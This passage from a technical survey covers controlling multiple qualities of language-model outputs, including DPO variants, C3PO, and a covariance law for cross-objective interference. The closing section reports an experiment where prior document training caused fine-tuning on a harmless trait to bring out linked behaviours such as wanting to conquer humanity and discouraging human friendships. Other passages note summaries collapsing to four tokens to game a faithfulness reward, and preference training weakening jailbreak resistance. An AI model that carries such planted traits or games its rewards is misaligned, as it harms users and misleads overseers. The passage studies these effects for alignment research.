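A simple test applies to all these methods:

1. Choose a set of prompts that had no part in training.
2. Request several levels of one quality, from low to high, and keep every other requested score fixed.
3. Sample several responses at each level.
4. Score them on every dimension, using a different scorer from the one that trained the model.
5. Plot the measured scores against the requested level.

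When the measured level of each dimension is plotted against the requested level of the target dimension, perfect control gives a diagonal line for the target and flat lines for the others. A flat line for the target means that changing the requested level has no effect, and a slope in any other line is spillover.

Dong and colleagues ran part of this test by requesting four levels of toxicity on 100 provocative prompts. *Persona Dosing* (2026) did something similar for sycophancy using activation steering, which adjusts a model's activations while it writes.

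| Method and quality | Requested | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM, toxicity (request 0–9, measured 0–1) | 0, 3, 6, 9 | 0.063, 0.086, 0.096, 0.104 |
| Persona Dosing on Qwen, sycophancy (both 0–100) | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 12.9, 37.1, 56.3, 80.5 |

With SteerLM, toxicity rose with the requested level, but requesting the maximum raised it by only 0.04. The predictor and the toxicity classifier use different scales, so requested and measured levels need not match, but such a small range suggests weak control. *Persona Dosing* came much closer to its targets, but only within the range that its calibration could reach. Of 28 requests for each model, covering seven traits at four levels, it could reach 22 on Llama, 20 on Qwen and 14 on Gemma. When a request covers several attributes, averaging their separate steering adjustments dilutes each one. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues,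 2025) reduces this dilution by using one classifier for all the attributes.

In SteerLM's examples, lowering the requested humour made the jokes milder on one prompt but made the model unhelpful on another, which is why the other dimensions need measuring too. When asked for a good way to spend a day, the model added a mild joke at humour 6 and a cheesier one at 9. When asked to tell a joke, it told one at humour 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any.

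Models can also take numerical requests without special training. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that turns words such as "funny" into sliders. Adjusting next-token probabilities according to the slider gave stronger and better-calibrated control than writing the slider's value in the prompt.

Chang and colleagues split the error in such a test into two parts. Let $z_0$ be the original text's scores, $z^*$ the requested scores and $\hat z$ the output's scores. Miscalibration is the part of the error that lies along the requested change, divided by the size of that change. Their measure of side effects, orthogonality, is the part at right angles to the requested change, divided by how far the output actually moved:

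$$\text{miscal} = \frac{\big\|(z^*-\hat z)_{\parallel}\big\|}{\|z^*-z_0\|}, \qquad \text{ortho} = \frac{\big\|(z^*-\hat z)_{\perp}\big\|}{\|\hat z-z_0\|}$$

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and a user wants difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. If the output scores 0.6 for both, difficulty has risen 0.1 less than the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25. Formality has changed by 0.2, out of a total movement of 0.36, so orthogonality is 0.55.

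In 2025, researchers gave models 2,048 requests to rewrite texts, each calling for changes to three of four qualities. Larger models were better calibrated. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects barely decreased, and even the best model had a median orthogonality (the measure of side effects) of 0.718. When asked for harder text with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B also made the text more formal.

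The model made larger errors when a request combined qualities that rarely occur together. Difficult texts are usually formal, and the median error was 0.404 for requests that followed this pattern but 0.535 for requests that went against it, such as one for more difficult but less formal text. The fixed formulas for the two qualities allow either combination, so the model's tendencies probably caused much of the difference. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Generating four responses with the small Llama and keeping the one closest to the request gave an error of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 from a single GPT-4.1 response. Good responses were therefore possible but rare, which is a reason to expect reinforcement learning to help.

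### Rewarding the match itself

Several recent methods use measurements of a model's outputs to train it. *One Model for All* (2026) puts the requested scores in the prompt and trains the model to minimise the squared difference between them and the reward models' scores for its response. *Output-Space Search* (2026) also rewards closeness to a numerical target, and its prompts include two examples near the target and one near its opposite. Users can choose to set targets for only some dimensions. The distance reward then leaves out the others, so it does not protect against spillover into them.

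Chang and colleagues tested how much the choice of reward matters. They trained the small Llama on requests to change either reading difficulty or formality, and measured average errors on new texts.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Total error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 responses | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
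| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

A model that returned every text unchanged would have a miscalibration of 1 and no side effects. The untrained model was close to this and copied 13.2% of the texts word for word. Training on total error ended the copying and produced much larger changes with about the same proportion of side effects. Rewarding only the requested change more than doubled that proportion.

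Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both qualities at once, which its training had not included. After training, the orthogonality score, where higher means more side effects, rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for requests that followed the usual pattern and fell from 0.330 to 0.317 for requests that went against it. They interpret the smaller gap as a sign that the model could control the two qualities more independently. But the gap closed almost entirely because side effects increased on requests that followed the usual pattern.

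## How do preference pairs and written feedback target one dimension or one context?

Training a model to follow requests requires attribute scores or reward weights, but many developers have only preference pairs, which don't record why someone preferred one response to the other. A model trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) can therefore learn from any difference between the two responses.

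### What a preference pair teaches

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse a simplified model in which each response has a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, such as warmth and length, and training changes only the weight on each feature. If $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights since training began, the DPO loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top \Delta\phi\big), \qquad \Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$$

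The first training step changes each weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between preferred and rejected responses. Suppose raters compare the four answers about leftover rice on warmth alone. They prefer A and B, the kind answers, to C and D, and the pairs differ as follows:

| Pair | Warmth | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A over D | 1 | −1 | 1 |
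| B over C | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B over D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The first step raises the weight on warmth and lowers the weight on accuracy by half as much, although nobody judged accuracy. Accuracy loses weight because one of the two kind answers is false and both unkind ones are true. More comparisons of the same answers would not correct the error, because the averages would stay the same. A feature with an average difference of zero can also gain weight if it correlates with the intended quality.

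Similar effects appear in real data. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) surveyed people about what they valued in AI responses and compared their answers with their ratings. Length, formatting and refusal wording, which the survey didn't cover, predicted ratings at least as well as measures of the qualities it covered. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) studied Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset. A model trained on Dolci resisted jailbreaks (attempts to trick it into ignoring its safety rules) less well than it had after supervised fine-tuning alone.

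The way developers produce the pairs can add another signal. If one model always writes the preferred response and another always writes the rejected one, training can reward the first model's habits as well as the quality of its responses. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared pairs from two fixed models with pairs from a larger pool, keeping the prompts and the difference in quality the same. The share of pairs that the trained models ranked correctly differed by about 27% between the two settings, which suggests that pairs from the two fixed models contained clues beyond quality.

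### Making pairs that differ in one quality

Pairs like B and D, which differ only in warmth, are rare, but developers can try to create them by editing one response. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer 32,000 prompts and asked GPT-4 Turbo to improve each answer with as few changes as possible. They used the revision as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. They compared this method, CLAIR, with three others on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

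| How the researchers made the pairs | Overlap in tokens | Best gain with DPO | Best gain with any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises Llama's answer (CLAIR) | 43% | 0.55 | 7.65 |
| A judge picks between two Llama answers | 39% | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| A judge picks between other models' answers | 18% | 1.10 | 2.70 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer always beats Llama's | 24% | −5.00 | 2.45 |

The gains are in percentage points. In the first and last rows, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every preferred response, but DPO did much worse with GPT-4 Turbo's independent answers than with its revisions. Supervised fine-tuning on the independent answers produced the 2.45-point gain, so they were good enough to learn from. The researchers conclude that DPO exploited irrelevant differences between the responses.

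CLAIR's best result required a variant of DPO that explicitly raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Ordinary DPO only widens the gap between the two probabilities, so both can fall. The gains also come from the best of 18 checkpoints, and on a second version of the test, CLAIR's lead over the next-best kind of pair shrank to 0.6 points. CLAIR also doesn't isolate a single quality, because GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together.

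Asking a model to change only one thing doesn't guarantee that it will, either. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, added typos to some film reviews, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether the reviews began with a vowel. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. In one case, this raised a reward model's score from −7.6 to −5.6, so a simple comparison of the two versions would suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that begin with a vowel.

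They solve this by rewriting the review a second time to restore the opening vowel. Both rewrites are free of typos and score −5.6, which correctly shows that the opening vowel has no effect. The researchers used this method to test reward models, but it could also supply training pairs in which both responses come from the rewriter. The method assumes that unwanted changes are equally likely in either direction. That assumption would often be wrong for warmth, because making "No. Throw it away." kinder usually adds words and making it curt again removes them.

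Developers can also add *ties*, pairs whose responses are equal on the target dimension but differ in other ways, and mark each response as preferred half the time. For example, responses A and B might be equally warm, but only B is accurate. DPO measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, so this tie pushes the model's odds of producing A rather than B back towards their original value, without teaching it that accuracy is worthless. A tie has no effect if training hasn't changed those odds, so Moya and colleagues select the ties whose odds have changed most. Their selection reduced reliance on unwanted features about as much as a larger random selection did.

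### MODPO: a margin for the other dimensions

If developers have reward models for other dimensions, they can include those scores in the DPO loss. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, developed such a method, MODPO. It trains on pairs for one dimension, $k$, and subtracts a margin that depends on the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\big[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big] - m\Big)\Big], \qquad m = \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{j\neq k} w_j\big[r_j(x,y_w)-r_j(x,y_l)\big]$$

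$h_\theta(y)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of response $y$. The weights $w$ add up to 1, and $r_j$ is the reward model for dimension $j$. If the preferred response is worse on the other dimensions, $m$ is negative and training pushes the model less strongly to favour it.

Suppose warmth and accuracy each have a weight of 0.5, and raters comparing A with D on warmth choose A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. D is more accurate by 1, so $m = -1$. The loss is lowest when the model's odds of producing A rather than D stay the same, because A's extra warmth exactly offsets its lower accuracy. B and D are equally accurate, so $m = 0$ and training still raises the odds of B against D.

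In theory, MODPO has the same solution as reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of the rewards. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, using existing reward models to simulate the raters. MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good overall, although reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. Training each model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. For answering questions from supplied passages, it took 9.4 hours with MODPO and 34.0 with reinforcement learning.

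MODPO also produced better trade-offs than training with DPO on both sets of pairs at once with weighted losses. But automatic evaluators scored every test, and for the questions on passages, the evaluators were the same reward models the researchers had used in training. MODPO keeps the weaknesses of a weighted sum, and each new set of weights requires training a new model.

### 2D-DPO: scores for each sentence and quality

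A preferred response can still contain a bad sentence. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score every sentence in a preference dataset on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. They used a separate prompt for each quality so that one score would not influence another. The weighted average of the five scores for sentence $k$, written $r_k$, sets how strongly training acts on that sentence.

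The method then pairs the highest-scoring sentences of the preferred response with the lowest-scoring sentences of the rejected one. With $N$ pairs of sentences, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\beta\, r_{w,k}\,h_\theta(y_w^k) - \beta\, r_{l,k}\,h_\theta(y_l^k)\big)\Big]$$

where $h_\theta(y^k)$ counts only the tokens in sentence $k$. If raters preferred a kind answer that contained one false sentence, that sentence could have little or no influence on training.

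Li and colleagues also trained a version that used only helpfulness, to separate the effect of scoring sentences from that of scoring several qualities. The table shows win rates for Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to difficult prompts.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 29.4% | 25.9% |
| Sentence scores, helpfulness only | 29.8% | 26.7% |
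| Sentence scores, all five qualities | 30.3% | 27.0% |

Adding the other four qualities improved results by at most 0.5 points, and the 95% confidence intervals are about ±2 points. The full method scored highest on each of the five qualities, but the differences in safety and correctness were minimal, and the researchers measured all five with the same prompts that had produced the training scores. The results therefore give only weak evidence that scoring more qualities helped.

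### MAHALO: separate outputs for each objective

MODPO and 2D-DPO reduce several scores to a single preference that updates every parameter. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, instead give the model several output layers, or heads, in a framework they call MAHALO. The heads share the rest of the network, and each produces its own next-token probabilities. Pairs about accuracy train the accuracy head, pairs about engagement train the engagement head, and both sets train the shared network:

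$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{(i)}(\theta_{\text{shared}}, W_i)$$

Here $W_i$ is the head for objective $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight given to that objective's pairs. A user can choose one head or mix the heads' outputs in any proportion, without further training. A model with two heads took 13% longer to respond and used 7% more memory than a model with one.

The researchers tested how accurate and engaging Qwen2.5-7B's mathematical explanations were. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs in which one response was more helpful and the other more honest.

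| Training | Accuracy | Engagement | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.711 | 0.501 | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| DPO on all pairs together | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| MODPO | 0.728 | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| MAHALO, accuracy or helpfulness head | 0.735 | 0.867 | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| MAHALO, engagement or honesty head | 0.727 | 0.884 | 0.605 | 0.360 |
| MAHALO, equal mixture | 0.725 | 0.873 | 0.612 | 0.353 |

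The conflicting pairs badly damaged the model trained with ordinary DPO. In theory, opposite labels on the same two responses should cancel out, so it is unclear why both scores fell so far. MODPO and MAHALO avoided the problem and had similar results.

The heads specialised only slightly. Engagement rose to 0.867 even in the accuracy head, so most of the change must have come from the shared network. This increase was welcome here, but separate heads would offer little protection if training for one quality harmed the shared network. In tutoring conversations, the equal mixture was slightly more engaging than ordinary DPO on all pairs together (0.451 against 0.446) but less accurate (0.689 against 0.704).

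### C3PO: turning one sentence of feedback into training data

All these methods need many judgements, but a user may have only one complaint. Written feedback can also be more informative than ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. But it is hard to make one sentence of feedback change the model's responses in some conversations without affecting the rest.

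Stephan and colleagues designed C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization) for this problem. Given the earlier request to answer specific Python coding questions with code only, C3PO assembles three groups of prompts:

| Group | Examples | Goal of training |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Write a queue class in Python; implement backpropagation in Python | Answer with code only |
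| Near scope | Recommend C++ libraries for trees; compare the popularity of Python and Julia | Answer as before |
| Out of scope | Date the Haitian revolution; explain relativity in a paragraph | Answer as before |

The method builds its training data in four steps:

1. GPT-4 lists categories in which the feedback might apply, such as data structures in various languages.
2. For each category, GPT-4 writes some prompts to which the feedback applies and others that only look related. Unrelated prompts come from an existing dataset.
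3. The model answers every prompt as it normally would.
4. For in-scope prompts, the model revises its answer to follow the feedback. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one.

The loss applies DPO to the in-scope pairs and supervised fine-tuning to the other two groups, with the model's original answers as the examples to imitate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out of scope}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near scope})$$

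The near-scope prompts matter because many rules fit the other two groups. For example, a model that stopped explaining anything about programming would handle the Python exercises and the Haitian revolution correctly, but would fail on the question about Python and Julia, whose original answer was in prose. Near-scope examples penalise this broader rule and show the model where the feedback stops applying.

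The in-scope pairs always come from the same two sources, the original model and the model revising its work. Stephan and colleagues prove that DPO then treats the following as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi^{+}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{-}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi^+$ is the distribution of revised answers and $\pi^-$ the distribution of originals. Any systematic effect of revision earns reward, whether or not the feedback asked for it. If the revised code also tends to leave out error handling, the model will learn that too. A $\beta$ below 1 exaggerates such differences. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy is proportional to $(\pi^+)^2/\pi^-$. Suppose two answers are equally likely after revision, but the first was a quarter as likely as the second before it. The trained model will then produce the first answer four times as often as the second.

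### How well C3PO kept feedback within its scope

The researchers tested 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral 7B, half written by them and half by GPT-4. Each piece of feedback had 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope prompts, some of which they kept for testing. Simple rules or GPT-4 scored each new answer from −1 to 1 by how much better or worse it followed the feedback than the original answer did. For in-scope prompts, the table shows the average score, where higher is better. For the other prompts, it shows the average size of the change in either direction, where lower is better.

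| Method | In-scope improvement | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

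According to the abstract, C3PO reduces overgeneralisation by 30% compared with putting the feedback in the prompt. The averages in the table show a larger fall, of 0.353, or 70% of the original change. However, C3PO follows the feedback 17% less strongly where it does apply. The other methods that reduced changes elsewhere had a much larger drop in how strongly they followed the feedback where it applies.

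DPO on the in-scope pairs alone changed responses to other prompts more than it improved responses to the intended ones. Adding the original answers to the training reduced this spillover and also raised the in-scope score from 0.326 to 0.563. The original answers may have preserved the model's general writing ability, since ordinary DPO can make even preferred responses less likely.

Stephan and colleagues tried a stricter constraint that made the model match the original model's whole probability distribution at every token outside the feedback's scope. The model then followed the feedback much less well within that scope. They also combined separate pieces of feedback by adding together the small sets of parameters that C3PO had trained for each. For ten pairs of feedback, this worked almost as well as applying each piece separately.

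These tests measure only the quality that the feedback mentions. They would detect a missing explanation in the answer about Python and Julia, but not an increase in bugs in the Python exercises. GPT-4 also determined where each piece of feedback applied, and a user who wrote one sentence of feedback might have applied it differently.

### Later work on written feedback

Later methods often keep written comments available during training. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders methods by how much of a comment they preserve, from the full text to a single number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to write responses conditioned on comments, as ALT does, first with existing data and then with new responses. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a judge comments on each response,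 and the model writes a second one with the comment in its prompt. Reinforcement learning on both responses then teaches the model to write better responses even without the comment. *More Than a Score* (2026) applies this combination of comments and rewards to recommendation systems.

These methods use comments mainly to improve responses, whereas C3PO also tries to preserve answers to unrelated prompts. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) is closer to C3PO because it teaches a model when to use information in its prompt. It uses the same preferred and rejected responses for four versions of a question, with no added context, misleading context, correct context or irrelevant context. The preferred response is always the correct one, so the model can't succeed by always trusting the added context or by always contradicting it.

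*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) ties a trait to a specially trained word in the prompt and measures how much of the trait leaks into responses when the word is absent. A word is a much clearer boundary than a description such as "specific Python coding questions", but some of the trait still leaked. On programming problems, leakage in a Qwen model ranged from 0.044 to 0.137 depending on the word. The words' accuracy on development data didn't predict which word would have the least leakage.

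## Why does training on one dimension change others?

Training on one dimension changes others partly because the qualities of a model's existing answers are correlated, as warmth and inaccuracy are in the rice example. Developers can estimate this effect before training by scoring a sample of responses. Changes on prompts not used in training are harder to predict and seem to have several causes.

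### The covariance law

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, by Yining Lu and Meng Jiang, gives a formula for the first effect. Suppose training maximises a score $s(x,y)$, which could be one dimension's score or a weighted sum of several. With a KL penalty, one step of improvement reweights each response by its score, as in the exact solution for reinforcement learning:

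$$\pi^+(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,e^{\eta s(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{\eta s}\big]}$$

The step size $\eta$ corresponds to $1/\beta$, so a weaker penalty means a larger step. For a single prompt, the new average of dimension $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[s_m] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[s_m\,e^{\eta s}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{\eta s}\big]} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[s_m] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[s_m s]}{1 + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[s]}$$

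The approximation replaces $e^{\eta s}$ with $1+\eta s$, which is accurate when $\eta$ is small. Carrying out the division and dropping terms in $\eta^2$ leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[s_m] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s_m] \approx \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[s_m s] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[s_m]\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[s]\big) = \eta\,\text{Cov}_\pi(s_m, s)$$

A dimension's average score therefore changes by the step size times its covariance with the trained score. The covariance is positive if responses that earn more reward also tend to score higher on dimension $m$, and negative if they tend to score lower. For a whole training set, the change is the average of the changes for each prompt.

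If the trained score is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term for each dimension in the reward:

$$\text{Cov}(s_m, s) = \sum_j w_j\,\text{Cov}(s_m, s_j)$$

A developer who knows how the dimensions vary together in the model's current responses can predict what a given set of weights will do first.

### The law applied to the rice example

In the table of four answers about leftover rice, each answer has a probability of 1/4. The three dimensions then have these covariances:

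| | Warmth | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Accuracy | −0.125 | 0.1875 | −0.125 |
| Brevity | 0 | −0.125 | 0.25 |

Both negative covariances come from A, the only false answer, which is kind and short.

Suppose training rewards warmth alone, with a step size of 1. The kind answers, A and B, each rise from 25% to about 37%, and C and D each fall to about 13%. The next table compares the exact averages after one step with the law's predictions, for this reward and two others.

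| Reward | | Warmth | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Warmth | Law | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| | Exact | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Warmth + ⅔ accuracy | Law | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| | Exact | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Warmth + accuracy + ½ brevity | Law | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| | Exact | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

The second reward keeps accuracy from falling. Warmth lowers accuracy's covariance with the reward by 0.125, and each unit of weight on accuracy raises it by 0.1875, so a weight of 0.125/0.1875, or ⅔, brings the covariance to zero. Rewarding warmth alone left brevity unchanged, but the new reward lowers brevity because it favours B, the kind and accurate answer, which is long.

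With the third set of weights, accuracy and brevity stay the same to a first approximation, but warmth gains only half as much as it did when it was the whole reward. To do this calculation, the developer also needs scores for every dimension they want to protect. If the four answers differed in a fifth quality that nobody had scored, no choice among these weights would reliably keep it steady.

The covariances change as the model changes. After one step with the second reward, brevity's covariance with the reward goes from −0.083 to −0.128, so a second step of the same size lowers brevity more than the first did, from 0.39 to 0.26. A covariance can also change sign during training, so a dimension may improve for a while and then get worse under the same reward.

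Lu and Jiang work through a case with only two possible answers, one good and one bad on dimension $m$. If $p$ is the probability of the bad answer, then

$$\text{Cov}(s_m, s) = p(1-p)\,(s_m^{\text{good}} - s_m^{\text{bad}})\,(s^{\text{good}} - s^{\text{bad}})$$

Suppose the model can give only A or D, starts out equally likely to give either, and is trained to be warm. Over three steps of size 1, the probability of the warmer but false answer rises from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The covariance between accuracy and the reward shrinks from −0.25 to −0.05, because the model now gives almost the same answer every time. A covariance near zero late in training can therefore mean either that the two qualities don't conflict or that training has already mostly eliminated one of them.

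### Nine ways of combining scores

The law holds for any method of combining scores into one number, so a more advanced method might still leave some dimension with a negative covariance. Lu and Jiang tested nine existing methods. Five combine the rewards, as a weighted sum does, and some of these adjust the weights during training. The other four combine the gradients, which are the parameter changes computed separately for each reward.

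In their main experiment, they trained three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They counted a run as showing interference if one quality fell from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range while another improved. Of the 30 runs, some of which used their own method, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was the quality that fell in all 19.

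The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Eighteen of those 19 runs were on the two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum caused interference, and nearly all the other methods improved all three qualities together. Results were similar with GRPO's clipped objective, where 21 of 30 runs showed interference, 20 of them on the Qwen2.5 models. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell from its peak in all except Qwen3-8B.

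The models lost only part of the accuracy they had gained. With a weighted sum of the three rewards, accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B rose to about 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, which was still 0.34 above its starting value. Reinforcement learning is often unstable, so the fall might have had nothing to do with the other rewards. When the same model was trained on accuracy alone as a check, it finished at 0.535, a drop of 0.059 from its peak, compared with 0.141 when it trained on all three rewards. Most of the fall therefore came from training on the qualities together.

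The same pattern appeared in other tasks:

| Task | What improved | What fell |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19 | Share passing the tests, from 0.565 to 0.424 |
| News summaries | Faithfulness to the article | Coverage of the article, from 0.241 to 0.054 |
| Following instructions | Meeting stated constraints, by 0.19 | Helpfulness, by 0.04 |

The news summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. A four-token summary can hardly contradict the article, so it scores well on faithfulness even though it contains almost no information.

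### How well the law predicts real losses

The law predicts the results on the instruction-following task reasonably well. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the reward on 42% of training prompts, far more than any other quality. It was also the only quality to decline apart from conciseness, which started at its maximum and could only fall. But the decline in helpfulness was small, about the same size as the variation between runs.

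On mathematics, accuracy fell by 0.14 from its peak, although it had a negative covariance with the reward on almost no training prompts. On news summaries, coverage of the articles collapsed, although its covariance was negative on under 2% of prompts. The law did not predict these declines. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the law being local, meaning that it describes one small step, while many small steps can add up to a change that no single covariance indicates.

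They also offer a theory of why this problem is worse in some models than in others, which gives conditions under which training keeps improving towards the best combined score. Progress can stall when the model gives the best response very little probability, when even that response has a low combined score, or when the updates from different tokens cancel each other out. The model may then settle on responses that are short and clear but wrong. The theory is a plausible explanation of the difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but it concerns the combined score, which can keep rising while one of its parts falls.

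### COVER: raising a weight when its covariance is low

Lu and Jiang turned the law into a training method called COVER. During training, it keeps a running average $\bar c_m$ of the covariance between each reward and the advantages that drive the updates. When this average is below a target $c_m^*$, COVER raises the weight on that reward:

$$w_m \leftarrow w_m\, e^{\,\alpha \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m)}$$

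Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight rises. If every reward is above its target, the weights don't change and COVER works like a weighted sum. The table shows accuracy on math problems for Qwen2.5-1.5B at different targets.

| Target for accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|
| None (weighted sum) | 0.358 | 0.149 |
| 0.15 | 0.351 | 0.165 |
| 0.20 | 0.389 | 0.128 |
| 0.30 | 0.383 | 0.117 |
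| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.101 |

At the highest target, conciseness dropped from 0.959 to 0.859. In programming, the share of programs that passed fell by 0.090 with COVER, compared with 0.141 without it, but the outputs again became somewhat less concise. On easier mathematics problems, where all the qualities already improved together, COVER made little difference. It did not prevent the collapse in the news summaries, and with a 7-billion-parameter model only one target worked reliably.

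These results support the covariance law less strongly than they appear to, because part of the gain may come from giving accuracy more and more weight, which a developer could do without measuring any covariances. The running average for accuracy normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached a target of 0.20 or more, and COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. At the highest target, accuracy ended up with 74% of the total weight. The one target inside the normal range, 0.15, did not help.

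### Why new prompts need another explanation

The law describes responses that the model samples on its training prompts. It treats each prompt separately, as if the model stored its probabilities in a table with a row for each prompt. Training on questions about food safety would not change such a table's answers to questions about tax, but it can change a language model's answers because the model uses the same parameters for both.

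A short calculation shows what this adds. Let $g(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the direction in which to move the parameters to make response $y$ more likely. A training step moves the parameters by $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[s(x,y)\,g(x,y)]$. For a response $y'$ to some other prompt $x'$, the log-probability then changes by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[s(x,y)\; g(x,y)\cdot g(x',y')\big]$$

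The dot product $g(x,y)\cdot g(x',y')$ is positive when the same parameter changes make both responses more likely. It is zero for different prompts in the imaginary table. In a real model, a kind answer about rice and a kind answer about tax probably share many parameters, and developers rely on this when they want warmth to carry over. This sharing becomes a problem if it extends to, say, a flattering answer about someone's business plan. Developers can't tell from the warmth training data whether it does, because that depends on what the model learned earlier.

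### Couplings from earlier training

An experiment from October 2026 created such connections on purpose. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, use "coupling" for a relationship in which fine-tuning a model towards one behaviour brings out another. They invented three characters, each with two behaviours that have no obvious connection:

| Character | Behaviour that later training targets | Other behaviour |
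|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity |
| Ducky | Explaining science like a playful rubber duck | Discouraging human friendships |

The training had two stages. In the first, the model was trained on 1,000 documents about a character, such as encyclopedia articles and stories, mixed with ordinary web text. It learned to predict the next token, as in pretraining, and the data contained no examples of how to answer users. In the second stage, it was trained on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behaviour. For Acaciawl, the questions were about the model's favourite animal, and the answer was the owl.

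The researchers then asked questions that would bring out the other behaviour, such as which tree the model liked best. They sampled 100 responses for each behaviour, and an LLM judge decided which ones displayed it. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Training | Responses with the other behaviour |
|---|---|
| Documents only | 0% |
| Questions and answers only | 0% |
| Documents, then questions and answers | 49–93% |
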